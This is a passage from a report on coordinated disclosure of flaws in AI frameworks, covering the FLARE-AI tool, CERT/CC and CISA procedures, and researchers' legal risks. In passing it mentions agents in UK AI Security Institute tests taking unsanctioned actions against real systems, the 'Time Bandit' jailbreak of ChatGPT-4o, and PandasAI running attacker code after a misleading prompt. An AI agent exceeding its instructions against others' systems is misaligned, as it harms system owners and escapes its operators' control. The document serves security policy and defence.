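| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | Attacks on AI systems |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Any flaw or incident in an AI system |

Of the three older forms, only CERT/CC's is meant for flaws like those in SGLang. CISA's and MITRE's are for incidents, so their length is a poor guide to the work of reporting a framework flaw. The team also examined CISA's form in July 2025, more than a year before VINCE-NT opened.

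FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. For example, questions about an attacker appear only if malicious use is plausible.

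FLARE-AI then gives the researcher a report in JSON-LD, a format that other organisations' software can process automatically. The researcher can download the report and send it themselves, or choose from a list of suggested recipients. By default, FLARE-AI does not store the report, which avoids creating a central collection of unpatched flaws that attackers could steal.

CERT/CC is one place a researcher can send a report. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, these reports arrive in VINCE, where CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review them. The two teams can then assign CVE identifiers and contact the affected vendors. CISA has moved to VINCE-NT, so a researcher who also wants CISA to act may have to report to it separately.

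It is too early to know how well FLARE-AI works. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Their *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* gave no usage figures, and none appear to have come out since. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

FLARE-AI is probably most useful for reporting problems with a model's behaviour. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. If the researcher names the affected models, FLARE-AI can suggest their developers as recipients.

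FLARE-AI offers much less for framework flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. They do not seem to have had frameworks in mind, since they count only two CVE identifiers related to machine learning, while vuln.today lists 39 for SGLang in 2026 alone. A researcher who finds a flaw in SGLang could report it to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, but could also use CERT/CC's own form. FLARE-AI requires seven fewer fields, though CERT/CC might have to ask for the missing details later.

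### One flaw in three frameworks

Suppose a researcher finds the same unsafe unpickling in three frameworks. A company maintains the first and has its own reporting programme. Volunteers maintain the second and answer private reports on GitHub. The third also accepts private reports, but nobody reads them.

| Route | First reports | Later reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each project separately | 3 | 1 to CERT/CC about the silent project | 4 |
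| CERT/CC, which accepts the case | 1 | None | 1 |
| FLARE-AI to CERT/CC, which accepts the case | 1 | None | 1 |
| CERT/CC, which declines the case | 1 | 3 to the projects, 1 to an independent CNA about the silent one | 5 |

CERT/CC would have good reason to accept the report, because the flaw affects several vendors. It recently handled a similar case outside AI, a flaw in how several companies' programs compare file names on Apple computers. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) covers all the affected companies in one note, although several assigned their own CVE identifiers.

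In this example, a shared channel means the researcher doesn't have to report to each of the three projects separately, but CERT/CC still has to contact them all. The number of CVE identifiers depends on whether the developers copied the same code or made the mistake separately, not on which channel the researcher uses.

More importantly, a coordinator can try to get everyone to publish on the same day. If the company releases its fix first, an attacker can study the change and look for the same mistake in the other two frameworks. A researcher who reports to each project separately has to negotiate the date alone.

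The researcher could also report the vulnerability directly to the company and the volunteers, and tell CERT/CC about all three frameworks on the same day. This takes three reports instead of one, but the two responsive projects can start on a fix while CERT/CC decides whether to take the case.

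## What legal risk does a researcher run?

A researcher who downloads an open-source framework and tests it on their own computer runs very little legal risk, even if the maintainers don't welcome the results. The risk grows when the researcher connects to someone else's computer, because liability under anti-hacking laws depends largely on whether the owner gave permission. The table gives a rough rating for each kind of work under US law, which governs many leading AI companies.

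| What the researcher does | Rules most likely to apply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Studies an open-source framework on their own computer | The software's licence | Very low |
| Scans the internet for exposed servers but does not enter them | Federal and state anti-hacking laws | Low to moderate |
| Runs commands on a stranger's exposed server | Federal and state anti-hacking laws | High |
| Tests a company's hosted service | Anti-hacking laws and the company's terms of service | Low if the company invites such tests, higher if not |
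| Publishes the flaw | Confidentiality agreements, and a ban on tools that break copyright locks | Low, unless the researcher has promised secrecy |

### Work on one's own computer

An open-source licence gives a researcher permission to look for flaws in the code. But a framework may depend on closed components, such as a chipmaker's drivers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 can apply to research on these. Section 1201 forbids bypassing technical locks, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted work.

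An exemption allows good-faith security research on computer programs. Exemptions last three years, and the current ones run until October 2027. In October 2026, the US Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* shows that supporters of the security exemption asked for its renewal, so it will probably continue until 2030.

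AI researchers asked for their own exemption to cover tests for problems such as bias, but the Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the office's Suzy Wilson, who said the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The refusal to grant an exemption was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office did not consider three common techniques to be circumvention: using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. A company that threatens a researcher under section 1201 for doing only these things therefore has a weak case. But without an exemption, someone who breaks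 encryption to study a model's bias is probably still at risk.

This gap matters little for AI frameworks. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) treats flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow as ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the existing exemption covers research into those. However, the exemption applies only to section 1201. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* warns that the exemption does not excuse a breach of contract or unauthorised access to a computer.

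### Connecting to other people's servers

Researchers often scan the internet to find out how many people a flaw affects, as OX Security did when it counted MCP servers. In the United States, the main law to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits.

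The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database. The CFAA applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not to people who use permitted access for a bad purpose.

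This helps a researcher who logs in to their own account and breaks a rule about how to use it. It is less clear how it applies to a Ray cluster with no login. The researcher could argue that nothing was off limits, and the owner could reply that the lack of a login doesn't give anyone permission to use the cluster. Noting that a server responds, and which version it runs, is much easier to defend than running a job on it.

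Federal prosecutors have also promised restraint. Under a 2022 policy, which the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes, they should not charge good-faith security research. The research has to meet three conditions:

- The researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
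- The researcher uses the results mainly to make that kind of product, or the people who use it, safer.

Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify as a good-faith researcher. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and may need that official's approval, before going ahead.

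Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) points out that a defendant cannot rely on the policy in court and that the policy does not prevent civil suits. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own anti-hacking laws, or prosecutors in other countries where a scanned server might be. A company can sue under the CFAA if an intrusion costs it at least $5,000 in a year, and because the cost of investigating counts, even a harmless test could lead to a lawsuit.

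In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted a temporary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), the court reasoned that the user who directs an AI agent, not the company that makes it, accesses the site. The ruling came early in the case and covers only the CFAA and a similar California law.

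By the same reasoning, a researcher who tells an agent to look for exposed servers is probably responsible for any access the agent gains. This could be a problem because agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, described in the same issue of *Policy Pulse*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. The CFAA requires intentional access, so a researcher might have a defence if an agent went beyond its instructions, but the Amazon ruling does not settle this.

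A presidential memorandum issued in August 2026 lets vetted private firms carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. A later *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not amend the CFAA or protect good-faith researchers, who still depend on the 2022 policy. A future administration could withdraw that policy without asking Congress.

### Testing a company's hosted service

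Someone who tests a hosted AI service has usually agreed to its terms of service. If they break those terms, the company can close their account or sue for breach of contract, even if no prosecutor would bring charges. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common tests of a model's safeguards.

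A researcher is more likely to lose an account than to face legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Repeated suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Researchers may also need the same account for unrelated work.

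Companies have good reasons to restrict tests. A careless test can slow down a service or expose customers' data. Companies also have trouble telling researchers from attackers, who can claim to be researchers if caught. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote bans any action that could harm the company's language models. That wording is broad enough to worry a researcher whose test might accidentally crash a server.

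A framework researcher can avoid most of these problems by testing a private copy of the same software. But if the flaw depends on how a particular company has set up its servers, the researcher needs the company's permission, usually through its bug bounty or disclosure programme, and has to accept the programme's conditions.

Some of those conditions concern secrecy. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy bars researchers from telling the public or any third party about a vulnerability without notice. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing, so that nobody is harmed in the meantime.

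Confidentiality is harder to manage if the flaw is in a shared framework. Suppose a researcher tests a company's chatbot and finds a flaw in vLLM. The vLLM maintainers and other companies that run it need to know, but a strict confidentiality clause could stop the researcher from telling them. The rules of GitHub's own bounty programme address part of this problem. They allow GitHub to pass technical details to an affected third party, but only after GitHub has told the researcher and the third party has promised not to sue.

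### Using AI models to find flaws

Researchers increasingly use AI models to look for flaws. The AI provider's terms are then another contract that applies to their requests, even if the framework runs on their own computer. The model may also refuse the requests.

OpenAI now gives its least restricted help only to users it has vetted. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for offensive security work, to these users. *Policy Pulse* reports that the model completes 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with its safeguards on. Users have to verify their identity and make legal declarations, which may be harder for a volunteer than for an employee of a security company. A volunteer can instead run a downloadable model, which no provider can cut off but which may be less capable.

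State laws could make providers more cautious. disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. None of the bills makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

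A Michigan bill counts an attack "assisted by a foundation model" as a risk whether or not the system's owner agreed to the test. Connecticut's law is clearer because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so a permitted test does not count. Ordinary research on a framework falls far below the thresholds in these bills, which are typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

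disclose.io nevertheless expects developers to refuse more security requests, because the bills give them a reason to block anything that looks like an attack and usually no reason to ask about permission. It presents this as an inference. AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it will be hard to tell how many refusals the laws cause.

### Publishing the flaw

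Publication alone is unlikely to break the CFAA, because describing a flaw does not involve entering anyone's computer. It can still draw attention to how the researcher found the flaw. That poses little risk to a researcher who tested only a private copy, but one who entered other people's servers may be publishing evidence against themselves.

Sample attack code carries an additional risk in a few cases. The DMCA also bans supplying tools that break copyright locks, and the US Copyright Office cannot recommend exemptions from that ban. Code that demonstrates unsafe unpickling doesn't break these locks, so the ban should rarely affect framework research. Researchers in China face much tighter limits on what they may publish or send abroad.

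Coordinated disclosure can help because it demonstrates good faith, as Cattell and Ghosh observe. Orca, for example, could show that it had written to SGLang's maintainers five weeks before it published. But good faith does not always prevent criminal proceedings. In June 2026 Latvian police opened proceedings against the cybersecurity expert Elvis Strazdiņš, who had publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company, according to *Policy Pulse*.

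### What companies promise in a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Longpre and colleagues drafted one for AI companies in 2024. A company that adopted their text would promise to:

- make no DMCA claim against the researcher;
- treat the research as authorised under the CFAA;
- waive any terms of service that would forbid it;
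- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues.

They also proposed a "technical safe harbour" to protect researchers' accounts. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that companies could not favour researchers they liked. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, stop testing if they came across other people's data, and keep a flaw private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

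The proposal was partly a response to weak safe harbours. Meta and Anthropic offered them at the time but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Even a generous safe harbour covers only civil claims, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

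A larger group took up the idea in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, two of the paper's co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, describe its main proposals as standard reports for AI flaws, protection for the people who submit them, and a central hub to pass the reports on. They warn that terms banning "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter useful research. They are mainly concerned with general-purpose models.

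HackerOne turned much of this into a standard text that its customers can adopt. HackerOne (2026) announced in January that adopters would treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some of their terms and support researchers sued by third parties. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw its protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice, but HackerOne names no one to settle the dispute.

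HackerOne's customers have to opt in to its AI safe harbour. Its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes and is more relevant to a flaw in an AI framework.

Small differences in the wording of a safe harbour can affect a researcher's legal risk. Under the Justice Department's definition, researchers must avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) adapted this definition for its own safe harbour and added harm to IBM, so a researcher might wonder whether an embarrassing publication would count. GitHub promises not to sue or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its rules, which is more reassuring for someone who makes an honest mistake.

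Most AI companies do not offer researchers safe-harbour terms. Piao and colleagues found such terms in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, which is about 54 of the 264 companies they studied, or one in five. The share may grow because the guide that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 includes a model safe-harbour clause.

Safe harbours also offer limited protection for research on AI frameworks. HackerOne's safe harbour text for AI research covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher scans the internet for servers running a vulnerable framework, those servers may belong to thousands of organisations, and no single organisation's promise can cover them all. The framework's maintainers can promise not to sue over research on their code, but they cannot give permission to enter other people's computers.

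### Protection in European law

A change in the law can protect researchers from prosecution, which a company's promise cannot do. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that a researcher who enters a system without permission commits no offence if the sole aim is to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them. The researcher must also do no more than necessary, seek no profit beyond normal pay, and promptly report the flaw to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The exemption does not cover phishing, malware or attacks that overload a service. The researcher must keep any data obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix.

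Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar exemption in November 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it. Researchers wanted protection from cases like one earlier that year, in which a court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to open the company's database, even though the programmer had reported the problem. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to give security researchers legal certainty.

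Another German proposal could make researchers less willing to report flaws. *Policy Pulse* describes a July 2026 draft that would have the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, pass software flaws to the foreign intelligence service, including those without a fix. A researcher might then have to choose between legal protection and keeping the flaw from the intelligence service.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

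Latvia published draft rules in July 2026 that would let researchers probe essential services and critical infrastructure. Organisations that received a report would have to fix the flaw, which is more than most laws require. But researchers who meant no harm could lose their legal protection if a fragile system failed during a careful test. The draft also leaves criminal law unchanged, and the government only explains that permitted research should not count as a crime. disclose.io proposed adding a test of the researcher's intent, which would be fairer because researchers can't control how someone else's system reacts.

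### Does fear stop researchers from reporting?

Researchers worry about legal action, but it is hard to show how many reports that worry prevents. In 2016 a group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published a survey of more than 400 security researchers. Sixty per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure, but 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure.

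Those answers suggest that fear affects how people report more often than whether they report. The survey came before *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy, and it was not about AI.

The evidence on AI research is weaker. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers delayed their work, shared results only with close contacts or chose less sensitive topics because they feared losing their accounts. Their evidence is informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, not a survey. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, so it could understate the problem. But they were also campaigning for a safe harbour and may have been more worried than most.

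Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), repeat the argument in a policy proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They write that AI companies discourage research by implicitly threatening to ban people. Because of the shared authorship, the proposal adds little independent support. Better evidence may follow, since *The disclose.io Newsletter* carried an appeal in 2026 for researchers to tell an academic project about their experiences of legal threats.

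Longpre and colleagues observed that much of the work on model safety used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them privately without risking the loss of an account. Researchers can run most AI frameworks the same way, so fear of legal action is likely to deter fewer reports about frameworks than about hosted services.

Orca, Oligo and OX Security all published flaws in AI frameworks that maintainers had ignored or refused to fix, and their accounts describe no legal threats. These companies can afford lawyers, so a student working alone might be more cautious. But in the SGLang case, the researchers' main difficulty was getting a response, which a legal safe harbour would not have solved.

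## What can CISA and CERT/CC do with a report?

A researcher who gets no answer from a project can ask CISA or CERT/CC for help. Both can check the flaw, contact the maintainers, negotiate a publication date and warn the public, but they cannot order anyone to fix a framework.

### How the two bodies are related

CISA is a US government agency, and CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA funds CERT/CC's coordination work, but the two publish separately, CISA through advisories and CERT/CC through vulnerability notes.

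Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, helps CISA with its cases. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how the laboratory's disclosure team, which Bean leads, connects researchers with vendors and mediates between them. A researcher who reports to CISA may therefore deal with an analyst from the laboratory.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law that lets the agency receive information about flaws "relating to critical infrastructure", which covers 16 sectors, including energy and healthcare. CISA lists AI and open-source software among the technologies it handles. A framework can qualify even if it was not designed for hospitals or power companies, but a researcher who knows that such organisations run it should probably say so in the report.

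CISA moved from VINCE to VINCE-NT in September 2026, which gave its disclosure team control of the platform it uses. Poireault reports that VINCE-NT also automates part of publishing advisories and produces more statistics about cases. CISA's closed cases stay on VINCE.

The split could make coordination harder for small projects. If both bodies are interested in a flaw, the maintainers may need an account on each platform, and SGLang's maintainers did not join even one. CERT/CC has carried on as before, and its list shows new notes up to 26 October.

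### Receiving and checking the report

CERT/CC emails the researcher a receipt number, which is neither a CVE identifier nor a promise to take the case. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the report is then "pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take it. During this time they can ask the researcher questions, and the researcher can add files or details.

Besides taking reports from researchers, Bean's team at CISA looks for flaws in public sources and receives some from CISA's own analysts, so it could open a case about a flaw that someone had described only in a public GitHub issue. The team first searches existing CVE records and old cases to check that the flaw is new.

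The analysts then ask the vendor to confirm the researcher's claims. If the vendor does not respond, the analysts can ask a test laboratory to assess the flaw's impact and check whether a patch or workaround works. The laboratory can also stand in for a researcher who stops responding. CISA can therefore confirm a flaw even if an AI project does not respond, though the laboratory would need suitable hardware to test some frameworks.

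CERT/CC can retract a finding after publishing it. Of 30 entries from 2026 in its lists of notes, two are retractions, one about antivirus programs and the other about a home router.

### Contacting the maintainers

Once CERT/CC accepts a case, it invites the affected vendors to a private discussion in VINCE. Everyone in the discussion can see who else has joined. Participants can also write to the coordinators through a private inbox, but they cannot use it to contact each other.

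CERT/CC asks each vendor four main questions:

- Is the vulnerability real, and if not, why not?
- Does a recent or forthcoming release already fix it?
- If not, when might a fix be available?
- Does the vendor need more information?

A volunteer could answer these questions in a few lines without promising to write any code. Even if they replied that the software is only for private networks, CERT/CC would know that someone had read the report and what they disputed.

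A company that ships the framework in its own product can ask to join a case it hears about from someone already involved. A company can also report a flaw it has found in a shared library to CERT/CC, which will contact the other affected vendors and, if asked, withhold the company's name. This could help a company that wants a framework fixed without revealing that its own product is vulnerable.

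According to another version of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA gives the vendor the researcher's name and contact details unless the researcher objects. CISA tells the researcher about important changes in the case, but not what the vendor has told it in confidence. The researcher may therefore know that the vendor has replied without knowing exactly what it said.

### When they publish

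CERT/CC usually aims to publish 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor. CISA may publish as early as 45 days after that first attempt if the vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, but it has no fixed deadline for a vendor that cooperates.

| Situation | CERT/CC | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor cooperates | Aims to publish after 45 days, with some room for negotiation | Negotiates a date |
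| The vendor does not respond | Publishes after 45 days by default | May publish after 45 days |
| Attackers are using the flaw | May publish earlier if the evidence is significant | May change the schedule |

The 45 days start with the first attempt to contact the maintainers, whether or not anyone reads the message. They therefore cannot delay publication by staying silent, but they may lose weeks if the message goes to the wrong address.

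CISA and CERT/CC can warn users about a vulnerability before a fix is available. When CERT/CC published its May note on SGLang, it had no patch to offer and advised users to restrict access to the server.

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, keeping it secret protects users less, and a warning lets users disconnect a vulnerable server or look for signs of a break-in. Publication may still attract more attackers. Neither CISA nor CERT/CC sets a shorter deadline for such cases, so the coordinators have to weigh these effects each time.

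When a vendor cooperates, CISA and Bean's team try to give users time to install a fix before publishing the details. This works best when a company knows its customers and can send them an update privately. An open-source project usually doesn't know who runs its software, and anyone can study a fix as soon as it appears in the public code. The maintainers of most AI frameworks therefore have to release the fix and the warning at almost the same time.

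Flaws that people report through CISA's disclosure programme are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose flaws it knows about or keep them secret for purposes such as intelligence work. CISA takes part in that process, so the exemption may reassure researchers who worry that the agency would keep a useful flaw secret. A researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese company has no similar assurance.

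### The public record

CISA can assign a CVE identifier at any point in a case. It oversees a group of CNAs and also acts as a CNA of last resort. The identifier matters because the US government's work on vulnerabilities depends on CVE records, as CISA and its partners explain in their July 2026 guidance.

Before CISA publishes an advisory, the researcher and the vendor review a draft. If there is no patch, the advisory describes other ways to reduce the risk. Bean's team prefers to get these from the vendor but will use suggestions from the researcher or the test laboratory.

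CERT/CC also shares a draft of the note and displays the expected publication date. Each vendor can mark itself "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown" and add a statement, which CERT/CC copies word for word. The coordinators can add their own comments beneath it. Vendors may still send a statement after the note is published.

The May note lists SGLang's status as "unknown" for all three flaws because the project did not reply, not because CERT/CC doubted the flaws, which the note describes in detail. One SGLang maintainer wrote on GitHub that the severity scores exaggerated the danger. If the project had replied to CERT/CC, it could have made that argument to everyone who read the note.

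### How they can influence a project

CISA and CERT/CC have several ways to encourage a fix or protect users without one:

| Method | How it can help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Maintainers may trust a known coordinator more than a stranger | They can ignore the message |
| Technical analysis | Maintainers have less checking to do | Someone still has to write the fix |
| Proposed patch | Maintainers have less code to write | Only they can add it to the official version |
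| Public notice | Users can protect themselves, and outsiders can offer fixes | Attackers can read it too |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | Federal agencies have to act by a set date | It places no duty on maintainers |

In the SGLang case, private contact and a finished patch from CERT/CC had no visible effect, but contributors produced fixes soon after two of the public notes. Public notice apparently worked best with this project, although users were exposed while the developers worked on fixes.

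CISA can use its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities to press the people who run affected software to act. For example, Langflow, a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, had a flaw (CVE-2025-3248) that let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in. The developers had already fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 when CISA added it to the catalogue on 5 May 2025. Federal civilian agencies then had until 26 May to deal with it.

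Adding Langflow to the catalogue gave agencies a firm deadline for installing the fix, although it did not produce the fix itself. Businesses had no such deadline, but CISA recommends that all organisations use the catalogue when deciding what to patch first.

In its catalogue entries, CISA usually tells agencies to stop using a product if no fix or workaround exists. That could worry a company with government customers, but volunteers who give their software away have much less to lose. The catalogue also cannot help with a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited, as was the case when Orca published its findings on SGLang.

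The law that CISA cites lets it receive reports and set procedures for coordinating disclosure, but does not let it order a private supplier to write a fix. CERT/CC, as part of a university, has no regulatory powers.

CISA has more control over federal agencies, which must publish policies for reporting flaws in their own systems. TechInformed, citing CISA's review of 2024, reports that researchers' reports through CISA's platform led agencies to fix more than 861 vulnerabilities. Without the total number of reports, we can't calculate a success rate. The figure is also weak evidence about AI frameworks, whose maintainers don't have to follow CISA's orders.

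### What CISA asks of suppliers

CISA also tries to improve suppliers' procedures before a dispute arises. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents and vulnerabilities. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners covers software suppliers in general and creates no new legal duty. TechInformed notes that the guidance does not set a single disclosure deadline or a required number of staff.

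In the guidance, the agencies advise suppliers, when judging how serious a flaw is, not to assume that customers have followed their security recommendations. In an earlier dispute over the AI framework Ray, Anyscale relied on such recommendations to argue that the missing login check was not a vulnerability. By the agencies' standard, Anyscale should have considered how people actually ran Ray, even if it was right about the design.

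Second, developers who fix a flaw should look for others of the same kind. This would have helped SGLang's users, because researchers kept finding unsafe unpickling in new parts of the code. The agencies also want suppliers to assign CVE identifiers to any such flaws they find themselves, so that users know about those too.

It is less clear how much of the guidance applies to volunteers. One footnote allows expectations of open-source maintainers to vary, and another recommends that suppliers of publicly available open-source software run a disclosure programme with public CVE records. Together, the footnotes suggest that open-source projects are not exempt, but the agencies do not expect every project to do what a large company does.

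The agencies do not explain which steps a small project can skip. Some of their recommendations, such as regular reports to senior management, make little sense for a project run by three volunteers. Such a project would probably do the most good for the least work by publishing a security contact and acknowledging reports promptly, since a coordinator cannot negotiate until someone answers. An intermediary could then take over much of the remaining work, such as assessing reports and assigning identifiers.

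### A response team for AI

The Software Engineering Institute created a separate team for AI security in 2023. The team investigates attacks on AI systems as well as vulnerabilities in them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. It draws on AI and security experts from across the university. Researchers use CERT/CC's ordinary reporting form, so they don't have to decide in advance whether a flaw is in AI or conventional software.

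The team started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their early lessons at the RSA security conference in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes are mature enough to build on. They also found that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose faults.

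CERT/CC's notes largely support the first conclusion. They describe unsafe deserialization in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, and a flaw that let outsiders read server memory in Ollama, a program for running models. Neither flaw depends on a model's output or behavior. An exception is a January 2025 note on "Time Bandit", a way around ChatGPT-4o's safety rules. OpenAI could not fix a problem like that by replacing one library function with a safer one.

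Other flaws combine the two kinds. PandasAI, which lets people question their data in ordinary language, could run an attacker's code after a misleading prompt. MS-Agent, a framework for AI agents, had a similar weakness. Developers can restrict what the surrounding program may do even if they cannot stop prompts from misleading the model.

One of the team's early lessons is now out of date. McIlvenny and Touhill thought that tools for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems were not yet good enough. With today's AI tools, the shortage has moved from people who can find flaws to people who can check and fix them. McIlvenny had estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would need to change.

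### How often does coordination work?

A noticeable share of CERT/CC's published work concerns AI software. Six of the 30 entries in two sections of its list, covering mid-January to mid-March and early August to mid-September 2026, are about AI products. Three of the six are from the later period, and one of those concerns Hugging Face's Transformers library, which wrote code from a remote source to disk before checking that the user agreed.

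The table counts notes on AI software from January 2025 to October 2026. CERT/CC's lists and Vulners' collection include three notes on SGLang, and the table adds the two from July 2026 described earlier. The true totals may be higher.

| Type of software | Notes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run models | At least 7 | SGLang (3 in the lists, 2 more from July), Ollama, ExLlamaV3 |
| Training and model libraries | At least 2 | PyTorch Lightning, Transformers |
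| Tools for building agents and AI applications | At least 4 | CrewAI, MS-Agent, PandasAI, Bisheng |
| Assistants and other finished products | At least 4 | ChatGPT-4o, The Librarian, LibreChat, Sentry Seer |

SGLang's maintainers gave no statement for the three listed notes or the two from July, and CERT/CC published all five before a complete fix was available. This poor result for one project doesn't establish a failure rate for AI software. The other 12 notes each concern a different product, and their titles don't show whether the developers replied or had a fix ready.

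Even a full count of CERT/CC's cases would make maintainers look less responsive than they are, because easy cases seldom need a coordinator. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws to AI projects and the maintainers fix 80 without outside help. The researchers take the other 20 to CERT/CC, which gets five fixed before publication. Only a quarter of CERT/CC's cases would then have a fix on time, even though the maintainers fixed 85 of the 100 flaws. The low figure would also hide CERT/CC's contribution, since those five flaws might not have been fixed without its help.

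CERT/CC may get involved in a case even when the vendor has not been difficult. Its *General Policy Questions* explains that it also considers whether a flaw affects several vendors or could cause very widespread damage. It may also step in when the two sides would benefit from a mediator. Vendors in these cases may be quite willing to fix their software, so CERT/CC's involvement does not necessarily mean that a vendor has been neglectful.

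A fairer test would be to take only the projects that had ignored a researcher and measure how many replied after a coordinator contacted them. CISA may soon be able to run this test with the case statistics from VINCE-NT, if they include when the researcher first wrote to the project.

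## How dependable is the public system behind disclosure?

SGLang's maintainers never replied to CERT/CC, but Orca's findings still received CVE identifiers and a public note. One US agency, CISA, sponsors the CVE programme, funds CERT/CC's coordination work and runs its own disclosure team. Problems at CISA could therefore affect most of the public services that researchers turn to when a project does not answer.

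### What researchers and users would lose

| Service | Who provides it | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | MITRE and the CNAs | Databases could give the same flaw different numbers, or none |
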